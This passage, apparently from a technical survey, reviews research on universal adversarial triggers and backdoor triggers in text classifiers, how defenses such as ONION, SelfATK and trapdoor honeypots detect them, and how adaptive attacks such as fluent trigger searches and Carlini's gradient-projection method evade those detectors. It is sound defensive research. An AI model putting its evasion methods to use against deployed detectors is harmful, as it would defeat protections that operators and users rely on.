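The filter deletes only "cf" at a threshold of 50, but at zero it also deletes "warm" and "funny", the two words the classifier needs to identify the reviewer's opinion.

Now suppose the attacker adds a fluent three-word phrase to another review, and the perplexity is 300 with the phrase and 110 without it. Deleting only one word leaves a broken phrase, so the perplexity might become 310, 340 or 295, depending on the word. The scores are then −10, −40 and 5, and a filter with a threshold of 50 leaves the whole phrase in place. Because the filter tests one word at a time, it doesn't detect the drop to 110 that comes from deleting all three.

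Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets against five backdoor attacks. It lowered the attack success rate, the share of triggered texts that get the attacker's answer, by 56 points on average, and accuracy on clean text by only about 1 point. In one test with a single trigger word per review, ONION deleted the trigger 76% of the time, but nearly half of the words it deleted were not triggers. In one clean review "soccer" scored 86.90, just above the 86.88 of the trigger "mb" in another review, so no threshold could remove "mb" and keep "soccer".

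As expected, ONION was less effective against fluent triggers. On SST with BERT, it lowered the success rate of a rare-word trigger by 60 points but lowered that of an inserted sentence by only 24. *RAP* (2021), a later backdoor defense, also found that ONION did well against rare words but failed against a natural sentence, because the sentence hardly changes the perplexity. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that results on newer backdoors also depend heavily on the attack. On AG News, one attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time after filtering, while two others still succeeded more than 98% of the time.

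One remedy is to delete several words at once, which Qi and colleagues tried using a genetic algorithm to search for the best set. With inserted sentences as triggers and BERT as the model, this lowered attack success by 84 points on a set of offensive tweets, compared with 41 for ONION, and by 91 compared with 63 on AG News, but by only 29 compared with 24 on SST. It also reduced clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points, compared with 1 to 2 for ONION, and took much longer. Qi and colleagues preferred the simple version, a sensible choice when most backdoor triggers were single odd words. Against longer and more fluent triggers, the slower method might be worthwhile despite the greater loss of accuracy.

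The same deletions can also be used to reject whole texts. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a version that treats a large change in perplexity as a sign of a trigger.

### ONION against universal triggers

Backdoor results don't carry over directly to universal triggers. An attacker who plants a backdoor can teach the model to respond to almost any word, whereas a universal trigger has to exploit something the model has already learned. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested a simplified ONION on both. In their prompt-based classifiers, a pretrained language model fills in the blank in a sentence such as "It was a ___ movie", and the program translates the chosen word into a class. They used RoBERTa-large, further trained on 16 labelled examples per class.

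The attackers had no access to these classifiers. They ran a gradient-guided search on the original RoBERTa for words that made it fill in blanks wrongly, and found phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues think that RoBERTa learned odd associations with these words from poorly cleaned web pages. Some triggers were for use anywhere, and others only before or only after the blank. The filter deleted every word whose removal lowered the perplexity, which amounts to ONION with a threshold of zero. The table gives attack success rates, here the percentage of correctly classified texts that the attacker could flip.

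| Triggers | SST, no filter | SST, filtered | Hate speech, no filter | Hate speech, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words, any position | 26.1 | 8.4 | 35.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 words, fixed position | 33.4 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 17.2 |
| 5 words, any position | 57.8 | 17.3 | 44.3 | 19.5 |
| 5 words, fixed position | 62.6 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 17.9 |
| Backdoor, 1 word | 99.9 | 79.7 | 99.6 | 87.9 |

Without the filter, randomly chosen words flipped the predictions for 12% to 33% of the texts. In seven of the eight comparisons, the filtered triggers did worse than random words of the same length, so the filter had removed most of what the attacker gained from the search. The filter lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points on SST and 5.0 points on hate speech.

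The poor result against backdoors is surprising, since their triggers were strings such as "cf" and "mn", which ONION should catch most easily. This may be partly because the attacker had six backdoor triggers to choose from, and an attack counted as successful if any of them flipped the answer. If three of the six point to the wrong class and the filter misses each of them a quarter of the time, independently of the others, at least one will get through 58% of the time. The attacker using universal triggers also had several tries, since those triggers came in sets of three, but the answer flipped only if enough of a multi-word phrase survived the filter.

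The searches took no account of the filter, so in the terms of the first section this is a test against a novice.

### Searching among fluent phrases

Song and colleagues designed their trigger search to get past a defender who checks whether the input reads like English. It uses a text generator, an autoencoder trained on a large body of English, to turn a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a phrase. The search changes the noise vector rather than swapping individual words, so every candidate is a phrase the generator might have produced anyway.

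1. Draw a random noise vector *n*₀ and let the generator turn it into a phrase *S*.
2. Put *S* in front of a batch of texts *x* with the correct label *y*, and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the noise. Choosing a word is a jump with no gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation of the choice.
3. Update the noise with the rule *n*ₖ₊₁ = Π[*n*ₖ + *η* ∇L(*f*(*S* + *x*), *y*)], where *η* is the step size, and generate a new phrase.
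4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 steps, and run the whole search from 256 different starting points.

Π keeps the generator's input vector within a distance of 10 from *n*₀. It is the same projection as in PGD training, where it is applied to the word embeddings instead. With a much smaller limit, the search finds only weak triggers, and with a much larger one, the vector leaves the region where the generator produces readable text.

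To choose among the 256 candidates, the attacker takes the lowest value of

score = *m*₁ + 0.05 *m*₂

where *m*₁ is the classifier's accuracy under attack, as a fraction, and *m*₂ is the average GPT-2 loss of the trigger. One unit of loss therefore counts as much as 5 points of accuracy. For eight-word triggers against negative reviews, choosing by accuracy alone gave a trigger with a loss of 8.88 that lowered accuracy to 7.68%, so its score is 0.077 + 0.444 = 0.521. The combined score picked one with a loss of 6.65 and an accuracy of 8.55%, for a score of 0.086 + 0.333 = 0.418. The attacker gives up less than 1 point of accuracy and lowers the perplexity from about 7,200 to about 770. Among the 256 candidates, fluency and damage were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.08), so the attacker could have both.

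Restricting the search to the generator's phrases weakened the attack. The table shows accuracy (%) on SST, where the classifier scored 89.0% on positive and 82.6% on negative reviews without a trigger. Both searches excluded sentiment words.

| Trigger length | Positive, natural | Positive, original search | Negative, natural | Negative, original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 43.01 | 18.92 | 19.96 | 9.10 |
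| 5 words | 25.85 | 10.67 | 17.11 | 5.26 |
| 8 words | 26.95 | 15.51 | 8.55 | 2.85 |

The trigger "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" still lowered accuracy to 8.55%. It is not quite grammatical, but it contains no strange words. To see how much the gradient contributed, Song and colleagues also generated 256 random phrases and took the most harmful one. Against negative reviews, the best random eight-word phrase left accuracy at 39.7%, so the gradient search helped a great deal. On SNLI, its value depended on the class. It was hardly needed for entailment pairs, because the best random three-word phrase already lowered accuracy to 0.09%. For contradiction pairs, the best random eight-word phrase left accuracy at 42.8%, and the gradient search lowered it to 26.8%.

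### How natural the natural triggers are

On SST, the two searches had similar grammatical error rates. The rate fell from 15.63% to 12.50% on Scribens and from 28.13% to 21.88% on Chegg Writing. If the count above is right, that is a drop from five errors to four and from nine to seven. The largest change was on SNLI, where the Chegg Writing rate fell from 20.83% to 8.33%.

GPT-2 separated them better. On SST, natural triggers were much closer to ordinary reviews in loss and word frequency but did not quite match them. On SNLI, their average loss was lower than that of the real sentences, so a loss limit low enough to catch them would also reject much real text.

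Song and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether texts seemed natural. The workers judged 44% of the texts with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of those with triggers from the original search and 83% of real texts. When they saw both kinds of trigger without the surrounding text, they preferred the natural one 78% of the time. Natural triggers are therefore harder to notice, but the workers still called half of the texts containing them unnatural.

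All of these measure naturalness. Song and colleagues did not run a filter with a fixed threshold, so their figures don't give a TPR or an FPR. They also measured the loss of the trigger on its own, whereas a real filter would score it joined to a review about something else. A phrase about children and parents may be ordinary English but still improbable just before a sentence about a car chase.

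### Adding fluency to the word search

An attacker can also keep the original word-by-word search and reward fluency within it. Arockiaraj and colleagues do this in two ways in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. They keep only candidates that fit a common pattern of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun (as in "irredeemably disgusting garbage"), and they look for the trigger that maximizes

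classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

The constant 5 doesn't affect which trigger the search selects. The search considers 100 candidates per position and keeps five versions of the trigger, because always taking the single most harmful word tended to produce nonsense.

This search lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 4%, below the 8.6% that the same team got with the original search. The constrained attack may have done more damage than the unconstrained one because its search was wider. The 4% figure isn't comparable with those of Song and colleagues, since this search may use sentiment words.

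The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because it uses perplexity rather than its logarithm. A rise in perplexity from 100 to 1,000, roughly the difference between readable and odd, raises the penalty by only 0.045, while the classifier loss ranges from 0 to 5. In the score used by Song and colleagues, the same rise counts against a trigger as much as 11.5 points of accuracy. The penalty therefore rules out gibberish with a perplexity in the tens of thousands but little else, so the part-of-speech patterns probably account for most of the triggers' readability. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not report the perplexity of their triggers or run them through a filter. Words like "irredeemably" are rare, so a frequency filter might still catch them.

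*LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) extends the attack on prompt-based classifiers by adding a fluency term to the search, which rewards each trigger word for being probable after the ones before it. Typical triggers are "Loading Results View" and "Related Articles Sega Console Controller". The paper then applies a version of ONION that deletes a word if removing it changes the perplexity by more than a threshold. The table gives attack success rates (%) on SST for the search without the fluency term and for the average LinkPrompt trigger.

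| Trigger length | Plain search, no filter | Plain search, filtered | LinkPrompt, no filter | LinkPrompt, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 52.2 | 27.8 | 41.2 | 28.7 |
| 5 words | 62.6 | 41.6 | 75.4 | 54.8 |
| 7 words | 87.9 | 39.2 | 62.6 | 63.1 |

Xu and Wang conclude that LinkPrompt withstands the filter better, but only the results for seven-word triggers clearly support this. With three words, both attacks reach about the same level, and with five, both lose about 21 points. Longer phrases may benefit more because each word has more surrounding words to make it probable. The filter also affected strong and weak triggers differently, which can't be seen in the averages. The strongest five-word LinkPrompt triggers fell from 99.8% to 46.1%, while the weaker ones rose from 51.0% to 63.5%.

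The filter made the attack more successful, probably because it also deleted words from the reviews, which left less text to outweigh the trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 9.8 points on SST and 15.9 on hate speech, several times the drop that Qi and colleagues or Xu and colleagues reported. Few defenders would accept such a large loss of accuracy. A higher threshold would keep more of the review but also more of the trigger.

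## Statistical and learned detectors of triggered inputs

A text that reads well may still get an unusual response from the classifier, and a second model may recognise triggers that a grammar check misses. Le and colleagues compared DARCY with five detectors based on similar ideas. OOD flags texts about which the classifier is uncertain, and LID compares the classifier's internal activity on a text with its activity on clean ones. ScRNN detects misspelled words. USE measures how much a text's meaning changes when its first few words are removed. SelfATK is a network trained on triggers that the defender found by attacking the classifier.

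All the results on triggers below come from Le and colleagues, who built a competing defense. They describe each rival detector in a sentence or two and report few of its settings, so a poor result may partly reflect how they configured the detector. Poor results may also reflect that OOD and LID were designed for images, and ScRNN for typing errors.

### Uncertain predictions

OOD stands for "out of distribution". The idea is that a triggered text is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier should be unsure what to do with it. The detector measures this by the entropy of the classifier's output:

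H = − Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the classes *y*. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the highest possible entropy, 0.693, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.056. The detector flags texts with high entropy.

The trigger search works against this measure because it pushes the probability of the target class toward 1, and so pushes the entropy toward zero. Smith and Gal (2018) had already described this problem for images in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, which Le and colleagues cite for OOD. When they attacked a network that tells cats from dogs, entropy mostly did worse than chance at picking out the attacked pictures. In one version of the network, its AUC against two iterative attacks was between 5% and 7%, so the network was nearly always more confident about an attacked picture than about a clean one.

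Smith and Gal had more success with mutual information. They ran the network 20 times on each picture, switching off a random part of it each time (a technique called dropout), and computed

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

If every run gives 0.5 and 0.5, as it might for a picture that could show either animal, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. If half the runs give 0.99 to "cat" and the other half give 0.99 to "dog", the average prediction has an entropy of 0.693 but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the mutual information is 0.637. The runs differ because the training data did not determine what the network should predict for such an input. Mutual information had an AUC of 66% to 73% against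 the iterative attacks.

Le and colleagues tested entropy, which had failed on images. Mutual information might do better on triggers, but it can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so a trigger that makes the classifier confident enough lowers both. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) also gives reason for doubt. It tested Gaussian processes, classifiers with smoother uncertainty estimates, and found that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the answer is wrong.

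### Distances to neighbouring examples

LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many dimensions the data around a point fill. On a sheet of paper, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times the area, and in a room, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times the volume. The rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance therefore indicates the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between a point *x* and its *k* nearest neighbours, where *r*ₖ is the largest:

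LID(*x*) = − [ (1/*k*) Σ log(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ) ]⁻¹

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69 and 0, their average is −0.69, and the estimate is 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the estimate is 7.1. Neighbours at nearly equal distances are a sign of many dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

Ma and colleagues argue that natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of possible images. An attack that can change every pixel moves an image off this part in directions where real images do not vary, so its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) should rise. Their detector compares the network's activations on an input with its activations on 100 clean examples to estimate the LID at every layer. A simple classifier, trained on clean, noisy and attacked images, then uses these estimates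 to classify the input. On three image datasets, the detector had an AUC of 97.6% to 99.2% against the strongest of five attacks. They also tried an adaptive attack that kept the LID low, and it failed at least 95.7% of the time.

The detector proved less robust than this suggests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* soon showed that images the network misclassified with high confidence could evade it, according to Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. Lu and colleagues then tested whether training the detector on high-confidence images would fix this. When they trained and tested it on the same attack at the same confidence setting, it caught 89% of attacks on small photographs at the lowest setting but only 40% at the highest. When they trained it on all the settings together, it caught less than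 45% at each setting.

These results suggest that triggers may be hard to detect, since the trigger search keeps raising the classifier's confidence after a text has crossed into the target class. The geometric argument is also weaker for text. An image attack can adjust every pixel separately, but a trigger adds the same few words to every text, and the classifier has usually seen those words in training.

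### Misspellings and changes of meaning

People can read scrambled words such as "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with little trouble. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues built a spelling corrector, ScRNN, on this effect (*Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, 2016). It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and the counts of the letters between them, regardless of order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network then predicts the intended words from the whole sentence.

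*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts an improved spelling corrector in front of a sentiment classifier. An attacker who changed one character per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector raised it to 75%. The corrector has much less to fix in a trigger, because the trigger search takes words from the classifier's own vocabulary and most of them are spelled correctly.

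The corrector might still react to a rare trigger word like "blutarsky", since its main vocabulary has only 10,000 words. But an unfamiliar word is weak evidence of a trigger, because genuine reviews contain unfamiliar words too. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used for testing, 5.25% of the words did not occur in the training reviews. If these words were scattered at random, about 64% of 19-word reviews would contain at least one.

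Word fragments make a trigger easier to notice. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and a search over its vocabulary can put these pieces into a trigger. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) describes triggers against classifiers that detect unfair clauses in online terms of service. In a small test with 19 people, readers were less likely to notice the triggers without fragments. An attacker can exclude fragments from the search, although some of the remaining tokens, such as "consul", still looked out of place.

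USE is named after the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns texts into vectors, with similar meanings giving vectors that point in similar directions. The detector encodes the text with and without its first *K* words and measures how much the meaning changes. Presumably, a trigger pulls the vector away from the meaning of the review, and deleting the trigger moves it back. But deleting the opening words of a clean review can also change its meaning. For example, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" loses some of its meaning without its first three words. The method also assumes that the trigger comes first, so an attacker could evade it by putting the trigger at the end.

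Le and colleagues used the same encoder in an easier test, comparing each attacked text with its original, which a real defender would not have. They used a similarity threshold from earlier attacks to remove texts whose meaning had changed too much. Two-word triggers still reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy to between 28% and 30% after this filtering, compared with less than 3% without filtering.

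### Results for the four detectors

The table gives the detection AUC (%) on the four datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for the novice attacker, who runs the original trigger search, and the second is for the advanced attacker, who discards the top 20 candidates at each step.

| Dataset | Classifier | OOD | LID | ScRNN | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 47.3 / 52.5 | 53.2 / 51.3 | 55.1 / 51.9 | 64.8 / 62.9 |
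| MR | CNN | 82.3 / 74.8 | 66.2 / 66.2 | 54.7 / 57.3 | 64.8 / 66.2 |
| MR | BERT | 38.4 / 35.6 | 55.4 / 54.2 | 52.0 / 51.8 | 49.5 / 53.1 |
| SJ | RNN | 34.3 / 34.5 | 48.9 / 50.7 | 53.6 / 57.6 | 65.2 / 70.7 |
| SJ | CNN | 82.6 / 59.9 | 71.7 / 67.5 | 59.8 / 55.0 | 74.6 / 72.7 |
| SJ | BERT | 20.9 / 21.9 | 61.9 / 62.2 | 53.4 / 53.1 | 62.5 / 65.7 |
| SST | RNN | 50.8 / 50.6 | 50.0 / 49.9 | 54.4 / 53.8 | 58.1 / 60.8 |
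| SST | CNN | 86.1 / 77.7 | 71.1 / 64.0 | 55.1 / 56.1 | 51.0 / 55.2 |
| SST | BERT | 33.3 / 31.3 | 48.6 / 46.2 | 50.2 / 53.2 | 55.7 / 51.0 |
| AG | RNN | 44.4 / 40.5 | 55.5 / 54.3 | 53.1 / 56.0 | 81.6 / 88.6 |
| AG | CNN | 67.3 / 63.1 | 79.8 / 79.1 | 53.6 / 53.7 | 67.2 / 69.4 |
| AG | BERT | 27.5 / 26.9 | 48.5 / 48.3 | 51.7 / 54.4 | 57.6 / 60.0 |

ScRNN never reached 60%, as expected, because it corrects spelling and the words were already spelled correctly. LID was close to chance on the recurrent network, and also on BERT except on the Subjectivity dataset. It did better on the convolutional network, with AUCs between 64% and 80%.

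The results for OOD depend even more on the classifier. On BERT, its AUC was well below 50% on every dataset, which means BERT was usually more confident about triggered texts than about clean ones. Smith and Gal's network was likewise more confident about attacked pictures. A defender could reverse the rule and flag texts that BERT classifies too confidently, which would raise the AUC on Subjectivity from 20.9% to 79.1%. An attacker who knew this could look for a trigger that changes BERT's answer without making it unusually confident.

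On the convolutional network, entropy worked fairly well against the novice attacker, with an AUC of 82% to 86% on three datasets. This may be because the network keeps the strongest response from each of its pattern detectors, wherever in the text it occurs. The trigger's words and the reviewer's words can then both affect the decision, and the conflict between them would leave the network uncertain. Le and colleagues did not test this explanation. Against the advanced attacker, the AUC on these datasets fell to between 60% and 78%.

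USE had its highest AUC, 88.6%, on AG News with the recurrent network. AG News has the longest texts of the four datasets, so deleting the first few words of a clean text changes its meaning less. But with BERT, the AUC on the same dataset was only 60.0%. The detector does not use the classifier, so this gap must come from the triggers that the two searches found. Skipping the top candidates did not help the attacker against USE, whose AUC rose in nine of the twelve cases.

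### False alarms when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are false grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose a service receives a million texts, of which only 1,000 contain a trigger. A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% raises 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be true, the FPR would have to be about 0.1%.

None of the four detectors comes close to this. At the threshold Le and colleagues report, OOD's best result against the novice (on SST with the convolutional network) had a TPR of 81.6% and an FPR of 19.4%. On the same million texts, it would correctly flag 816 and wrongly flag nearly 194,000. USE's best result had an FPR of 22.7%, or about 227,000 false alarms. A service could perhaps use such a detector to choose texts for a slower check, but it could not reject every text the detector flags.

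SelfATK is the only one of the five whose false positive rate (FPR) was low enough in some tests. On Movie Reviews with the convolutional network, it caught 94.1% of the novice's attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, which would give 941 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. That FPR is uncertain, because if the test set was a tenth of the dataset, or about 1,100 reviews, 0.1% corresponds to a single wrongly flagged review.

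### SelfATK: training on the defender's own triggers

To build SelfATK, the defender runs the original trigger search against the classifier several times and trains a network to recognise texts that contain the resulting triggers. Unlike a blacklist, the network may also recognise triggers that resemble the known ones. The table shows its TPR and FPR (%) against both attackers.

| Dataset | Classifier | TPR, novice | TPR, advanced | FPR, novice | FPR, advanced |
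|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 93.9 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MR | CNN | 94.1 | 40.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MR | BERT | 87.5 | 95.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| SJ | RNN | 98.9 | 69.3 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| SJ | CNN | 97.1 | 46.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| SJ | BERT | 97.9 | 94.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| SST | RNN | 37.1 | 35.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| SST | CNN | 67.8 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SST | BERT | 65.7 | 82.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| AG | RNN | 89.5 | 83.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
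| AG | CNN | 90.4 | 69.4 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| AG | BERT | 99.6 | 84.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Against the novice attacker, SelfATK caught at least 87% of attacks on every dataset except SST. The defender and the novice run the same search on the same classifier, so they are likely to find similar triggers. Le and colleagues attribute the exception to the number of "artifacts" in SST, which are accidental associations between words and labels that a trigger can exploit. SelfATK learns only the artifacts its own searches find, and SST has too many for it to cover.

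The same account explains why the TPR for the convolutional network fell when the attacker skipped the top 20 candidates and used triggers that the defender's searches had passed over. It fell from 94.1% to 40.0% on Movie Reviews, from 97.1% to 46.0% on Subjectivity and from 67.8% to 23.8% on SST. Wallace and colleagues' finding that many different triggers are about equally effective also supports this account. A fall of about 50 points is a serious weakness because this attacker doesn't even know that a detector exists.

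The BERT results do not fit this explanation. If skipping the best candidates leads the attacker to triggers that SelfATK has not found, the TPR should fall there too, but it rose from 87.5% to 95.2% on Movie Reviews and from 65.7% to 82.5% on SST. It fell from 99.6% to 84.0% on AG News and slightly on Subjectivity. Le and colleagues write that DARCY with five trapdoors per class outperformed the other detectors against this attacker. On Movie Reviews with BERT, however, SelfATK detected 95.2% of attacks and DARCY 85.3%, at almost the same FPR.

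Chance could explain some of this. Le and colleagues averaged at least three runs, and three runs with two target classes produce only six triggers. Since every attacked text in a run contains the same trigger, a detector may well catch nearly all of those texts or almost none. The rise on SST looks like the effect of catching one more trigger by chance, because 65.7% is close to four out of six and 82.5% is close to five. The fall on the convolutional network is harder to attribute to chance, because it occurred on all four datasets and was larger on three of them.

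Another possibility is that different triggers have similar effects inside BERT, so a detector that uses BERT's internal representation could recognise triggers it was never trained on. This is a guess, because Le and colleagues do not say what the SelfATK network takes as input.

The threshold may also make the fall look worse than it was. For the recurrent and convolutional networks, every AUC that Le and colleagues report for SelfATK equals, up to rounding, the average of the TPR and the share of clean texts that the detector lets through. On Movie Reviews with the convolutional network, for example, the average of 40.0% and 99.6% is 69.8%, the AUC they report. The AUC equals this average when a detector gives only yes-or-no answers and ties count as half. They therefore seem to have computed the AUC at a single threshold. In this example, a lower threshold might have caught more than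 40% of the attacks, but with more false alarms than the 0.4% they measured.

Against the advanced attacker, the AUC, FPR and TPR for the recurrent network on Subjectivity (80.7%, 8.0% and 69.3%) are suspiciously close to those for the convolutional network on AG News (80.7%, 8.0% and 69.4%). This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The detection figures also do not show how much harm the missed triggers did. Skipping the top candidates makes a trigger weaker, so the model may still have classified some of the texts that SelfATK missed correctly. Smith and Gal reported their image results both with and without failed attacks, and the same calculation here would show how many successful attacks SelfATK missed.

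Le and colleagues also write that SelfATK makes the classifier less accurate, but they give no F1 score for it. A separate detector doesn't change the classifier's answers, so the loss would have to come from clean texts that the detector wrongly rejects, about one in sixteen with BERT on Subjectivity.

One improvement would be to vary the defender's own search, for instance by skipping the top 20 candidates in some runs so that the detector also learns weaker triggers. Wang and Bansal's reading system became much more robust when they varied the distractors in its training data, and SelfATK might benefit similarly. However, an adaptive attacker could copy this procedure to train a surrogate detector. Le and colleagues tested DARCY against such an attacker but report no such test for SelfATK.

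## Trapdoors in image classifiers and the attacks that avoided them

SelfATK can miss triggers that the defender's own searches did not find. A defender who could influence what the attacker finds would have less to guess about. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tried this by planting weaknesses, called trapdoors, in image classifiers. They expected an attacker's search to find these before any others. DARCY later did the same with words.

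The paper's subtitle uses the term "honeypots", which in security means decoy systems that look easy to break into and so expose intruders. The method of planting trapdoors comes from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker keeps the pattern secret. Shan and colleagues instead let the attacker find the pattern, since the defender can measure in advance how the network responds to it. They chose this approach because they doubted anyone could stop attackers from finding adversarial examples.

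### Planting and recognising a pattern

To protect one class *t*, the defender does the following:

1. Choose a pattern Δ, such as a small square of random noise, and blend it faintly into the image. Each pixel under the square becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the pattern's value, so a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern value of 50 changes to 185.
2. Add the pattern to randomly chosen training images, label these copies *t*, and train the network on them together with the normal images. Training minimizes L(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λ* L(*f*(*x* + Δ), *t*), where *y* is the correct label and *λ* sets the weight of the second task.
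3. Run the trained network on many images that contain the pattern and record the activations *g*, the list of numbers just before the final output. Their average is the trapdoor's signature *S*.
4. For each new image that the network labels *t*, compute the cosine similarity between its activations and the signature, and flag the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold to allow a chosen false positive rate on clean images.

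The cosine similarity is

cos(*g*(*x*), *S*) = *g*(*x*) · *S* / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*S*‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the signature is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.9. A clean image with activations (3, 4) has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 and passes. An attacked image with activations (12, 5) has a similarity of 12/13 ≈ 0.92, so the detector flags it.

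To protect every class, the defender plants a different pattern of five small, randomly placed squares for each one. Shan and colleagues put 1,283 trapdoors into a network that recognises 1,283 faces, and each still worked on at least 97% of images. Across their four tasks, trapdoors for all classes lowered clean accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point and increased training time by at most 50%.

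### Why the search should end at the trapdoor

An attacker who wants the label *t* starts from an image and follows the gradient to lower the loss for that label. Training has already made the pattern lower this loss on almost every image. Shan and colleagues therefore picture the trapdoor as a wide new valley in the loss surface, which a search that always moves downhill is likely to enter. The detector can catch an attacked image that doesn't reproduce the pattern's squares, as long as it causes activations similar to the pattern's.

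Shan and colleagues also prove that an image whose activations closely resemble those caused by the pattern will very probably receive the label *t*. But the detector relies on the converse, that an attacked image which receives the label *t* will have such activations. They acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, so the support for the converse comes from experiments.

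Shan and colleagues ran six standard attacks on networks that classify handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces. With every class protected, the detector caught between 94% and 100% of attacks for each combination of attack and network at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%. On a traffic-sign network without trapdoors, attacked and clean images had similar scores, which confirms that the planted pattern changed where the attacks ended up.

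The trapdoor detector also caught the high-confidence attack images that LID misses. When Shan and colleagues raised one attack's confidence setting from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate fell below 2% on all four tasks, while the trapdoor detector's stayed between 97% and 100%. They suggest that a search for high confidence is less likely to stop at a shallow local minimum and more likely to reach the trapdoor. If so, a search that keeps pushing toward the target class, as the original trigger search does for text, would be easier to detect.

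Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's weights but not its training data or the detector. They also tested attackers who tried to remove the trapdoors. One trained a copy of the network by querying it, but the copy learned the trapdoors too, and the detector caught over 95% of the resulting attacks. Another knew the exact pattern and retrained the network to ignore it. Attacks computed on this retrained network mostly escaped detection, but no more than 6.7% of them fooled the protected network. Even attacks computed on the network as it was before the defender planted the trapdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time. Because all of these attackers searched on a network other than the protected one, the results do not rule out further weaknesses that a search on the protected network could find.

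### Carlini's partial break

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for adversarial images on the protected network. Using code that Shan and colleagues gave him before publication, he attacked the baseline version of the defense, which compares every image with a fixed signature. In his main attack, the attacker has the network and the signature and may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, the limit within which Shan and colleagues claimed the defense was robust. They had reported an AUC of at least 97% against existing attacks and 76% against their strongest adaptive attack, which they allowed 6.3 times as much distortion.

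Carlini began with the usual method for evading a detector and maximized

classification loss − *λ* × similarity to the signature

The first term rewards a wrong answer and the second penalizes activations that resemble the trapdoor's. After trial and error, Carlini set *λ* to 8, because 5 was too small and 10 too large. This lowered the AUC to 46%, slightly worse than chance for the defender. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why the results differed.

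A weighted sum can spend too much of the allowed distortion on one goal. The image may fool the network thoroughly but remain easy to detect, or the reverse. Carlini's improved attack works on one goal at a time:

1. If the network already misclassifies the image, take a step that lowers its similarity to the signature.
2. If the network still classifies it correctly, take a step that raises the classification loss, after removing the part of the step that would change the similarity.
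3. Scale the total change back to the allowed size if necessary, and repeat.

Write *g*ₓ for the gradient of the classification loss and *g*ₛ for the gradient of the similarity. Removing the part of *g*ₓ that lies along *g*ₛ gives the step

*g*ₓ − *g*ₛ (*g*ₛ · *g*ₓ) / ‖*g*ₛ‖²

With *g*ₓ = (3, 1) and *g*ₛ = (2, 0), the result is (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). The original step would have raised both the loss and the similarity, whereas the new one raises the loss and, if the step is small, leaves the similarity almost unchanged. (Carlini's paper divides by ‖*g*ₛ‖‖*g*ₓ‖ instead, which gives a step at right angles to *g*ₛ only when both gradients have the same length or are already at right angles.)

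The improved attack lowered the AUC to 2%. At an FPR of 10%, the detector caught none of the attacked images. Carlini took two and a half hours from opening the code to the final result, and he published a recording of the whole session.

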